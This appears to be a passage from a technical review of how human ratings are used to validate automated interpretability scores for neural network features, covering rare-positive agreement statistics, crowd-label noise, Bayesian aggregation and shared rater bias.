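Selecting extreme cases can also raise the correlation between a score and human results. Zimmermann and colleagues used their score to pick the 42 units it ranked easiest to interpret and the 42 it ranked hardest in each of two networks, then had 236 people answer questions about them. People did much better on the units with high scores. This is strong evidence that the score can predict new human results, because the researchers calculated it before collecting the answers. But the correlation of 0.85 in these data doesn't show that the score works better than the earlier 0.80 suggests, because the sample left out the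 units in the middle.

### When positive answers are rare

Jin and colleagues report a 97.3% match between people and GPT-5-mini, which is harder to interpret without the share of positive answers. The table shows what this match would mean for 450 predictions if the person and the model gave the same number of positive answers.

| Share of positive answers | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa | Texts marked positive by at least one | Texts marked positive by both |
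|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 94.2% | 0.54 | 20 | 7 |
| 10% | 82.0% | 0.85 | 51 | 39 |
| 33% | 55.6% | 0.94 | 156 | 144 |

In every row, the person and the model disagree on about 12 texts. Those 12 are more than half of the texts that either of them marked as positive if 3% of the answers are positive, but only a small share if a third are, as in the one set of texts that Jin and colleagues print.

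Rare positives also make rating errors more damaging. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) chose five neurons with unambiguous explanations, such as "lizard", and had nine paid online workers label each of 300 images. About 13% of the labels were wrong.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 images show a lizard and one worker labels all 10,000 with an error rate of 13%. The worker finds 87 of the lizards but also reports lizards in 1,287 other images, so only 6% of the positive labels are correct. A neuron that activated only on lizards would then have a correlation of 0.21 with the labels. If half the images showed lizards, the correlation would be 0.74 at the same error rate.

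### Reducing the noise in crowd ratings

Oikarinen and colleagues developed two ways to reduce this problem. Both also appear in the final version of their paper, *Beyond Top Activations*, published in 2026 at CVPR, a computer-vision conference.

They first choose which images people should label. A random selection would contain few images of a rare concept, so they use SigLIP, a model that estimates how well an image matches a phrase, to find images that probably show the concept. They select images more often if SigLIP's estimate and the neuron's activation are both high. To keep the result unbiased, they weight each image by $p/q$, where $p$ is its chance of selection in a uniform sample and $q$ is its actual chance.

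They then combine the workers' answers using Bayes' rule. If $a$ of $m$ workers say that the concept is present, the probability that it really is present is

$$P = \frac{\beta(1-\eta)^a\eta^{m-a}}{\beta(1-\eta)^a\eta^{m-a} + (1-\beta)\eta^a(1-\eta)^{m-a}}$$

where $\eta$ is the error rate and $\beta$ is the probability before anyone has looked at the image. With an error rate of 13% and a prior probability of 1%, one "yes" raises the probability to only 6%. Two raise it to 31% and three to 75%. A majority vote would treat the concept as present in all three cases. The researchers can also use SigLIP's estimate as the prior. If SigLIP puts the probability at 50%, two positive answers raise it to 98%.

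According to *Beyond Top Activations*, its choice of images reduces the number needed for the same accuracy by a factor of about 13, and its Bayesian method reduces the number of ratings per image by a factor of about three. Together they cut costs by a factor of about 40. The 2025 version reported larger factors, about 30 for images and five for ratings. Its main study used 90 images per explanation and two workers per image, and cost $0.72 per explanation. Based on their pilot study, the researchers expected the estimated correlation to be off by about 16% with a uniform prior and 12% with SigLIP's estimates.

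When a model's estimates are used as the prior, the "human" result depends partly on the model and will tend to agree with scores from the same model, which makes it less useful for validating those scores. The 2025 version may show a small sign of this. For one network, an explanation method, Describe-and-Dissect, ranked fourth of five by SigLIP's automated score, second in the human study with the uniform prior, and third in the human study with SigLIP's prior. The differences are small compared with their standard errors, so this may be chance, but a uniform prior is the safer choice for validation.

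The method is also harder to apply to ratings of interpretability. The researchers could count the workers' mistakes because an image either shows a lizard or doesn't. But when two people disagree about whether a feature is interpretable, neither has necessarily made a mistake.

### Disagreement that isn't random error

People may disagree about a feature because one of them misread an example or made an unlucky guess. More raters or more questions reduce the effect of such errors. Knowing a person's confidence and reaction time for each answer could also help researchers identify guesses. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) released the human data that Zimmermann and colleagues later used. The full set has more than 130,000 responses, each with both measures.

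Raters may also mean different things by "interpretable". If a feature activates on "the" in mathematical text, one rater may score it high because the pattern is clear, while another scores it low because the pattern seems trivial. Raters also differ on whether to accept a pattern with a few exceptions.

Ratings also depend on what the rater knows. A feature for a particular kind of legal clause may be obvious to a lawyer and look like noise to someone else. Jin and colleagues' annotators had high-school-level English, so they may have missed patterns that depend on unusual words or idioms. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020), which studied a different kind of explanation, suggests that participants' ability in its task probably depended on prior knowledge, experience with data and perhaps personality. It describes any universal measure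 of interpretability as ill-defined.

Researchers could separate random error from differences in standards by having people rate the same features again after a few weeks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one person's two sets of ratings correlate at 0.85, while two different people's ratings correlate at 0.60. Then 60% of the variance comes from judgements that people share, 25% from each person's own lasting standards, and 15% from random error. A model that captured only the shared part could reach a correlation of 0.77 with one person's ratings. If it also captured that person's standards, it could reach 0.92, but its correlation with other people's ratings would not improve.

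Averaging over more people reduces the effect of random errors and personal standards, but the average still depends on who the raters were. A group of lawyers and a group of programmers could each produce very reliable ratings and still rank the features differently. The lawyers' ratings would then be the wrong target for a score meant to predict what programmers will understand.

Errors that people and models share are the hardest to detect because they increase agreement. Suppose that half the variance in each person's ratings and in the model's reflects true interpretability, 30% comes from a bias they all share, and 20% is separate random error. Ratings from any two people, or from a person and the model, then have a correlation of 0.8. Correcting for the random error with the attenuation formula raises this to 1, as if the model measured exactly what it should. But each rater's correlation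 with true interpretability is only $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.71. The formula can't reveal the bias because it counts all shared variance as true variance. Averaging over more raters would reduce the random error but not the bias.

Showing only the strongest activations is one way to create such a bias, because a polysemantic neuron can then look clear to both people and language models. When Oikarinen and colleagues had people test explanations on inputs from the whole range of activations, two recent methods based on language models had average correlations of about 0.12, compared with 0.19 for a simpler method fitted to all activation levels. They attribute this partly to the language models having seen only strongly activating inputs, which made their explanations too specific.
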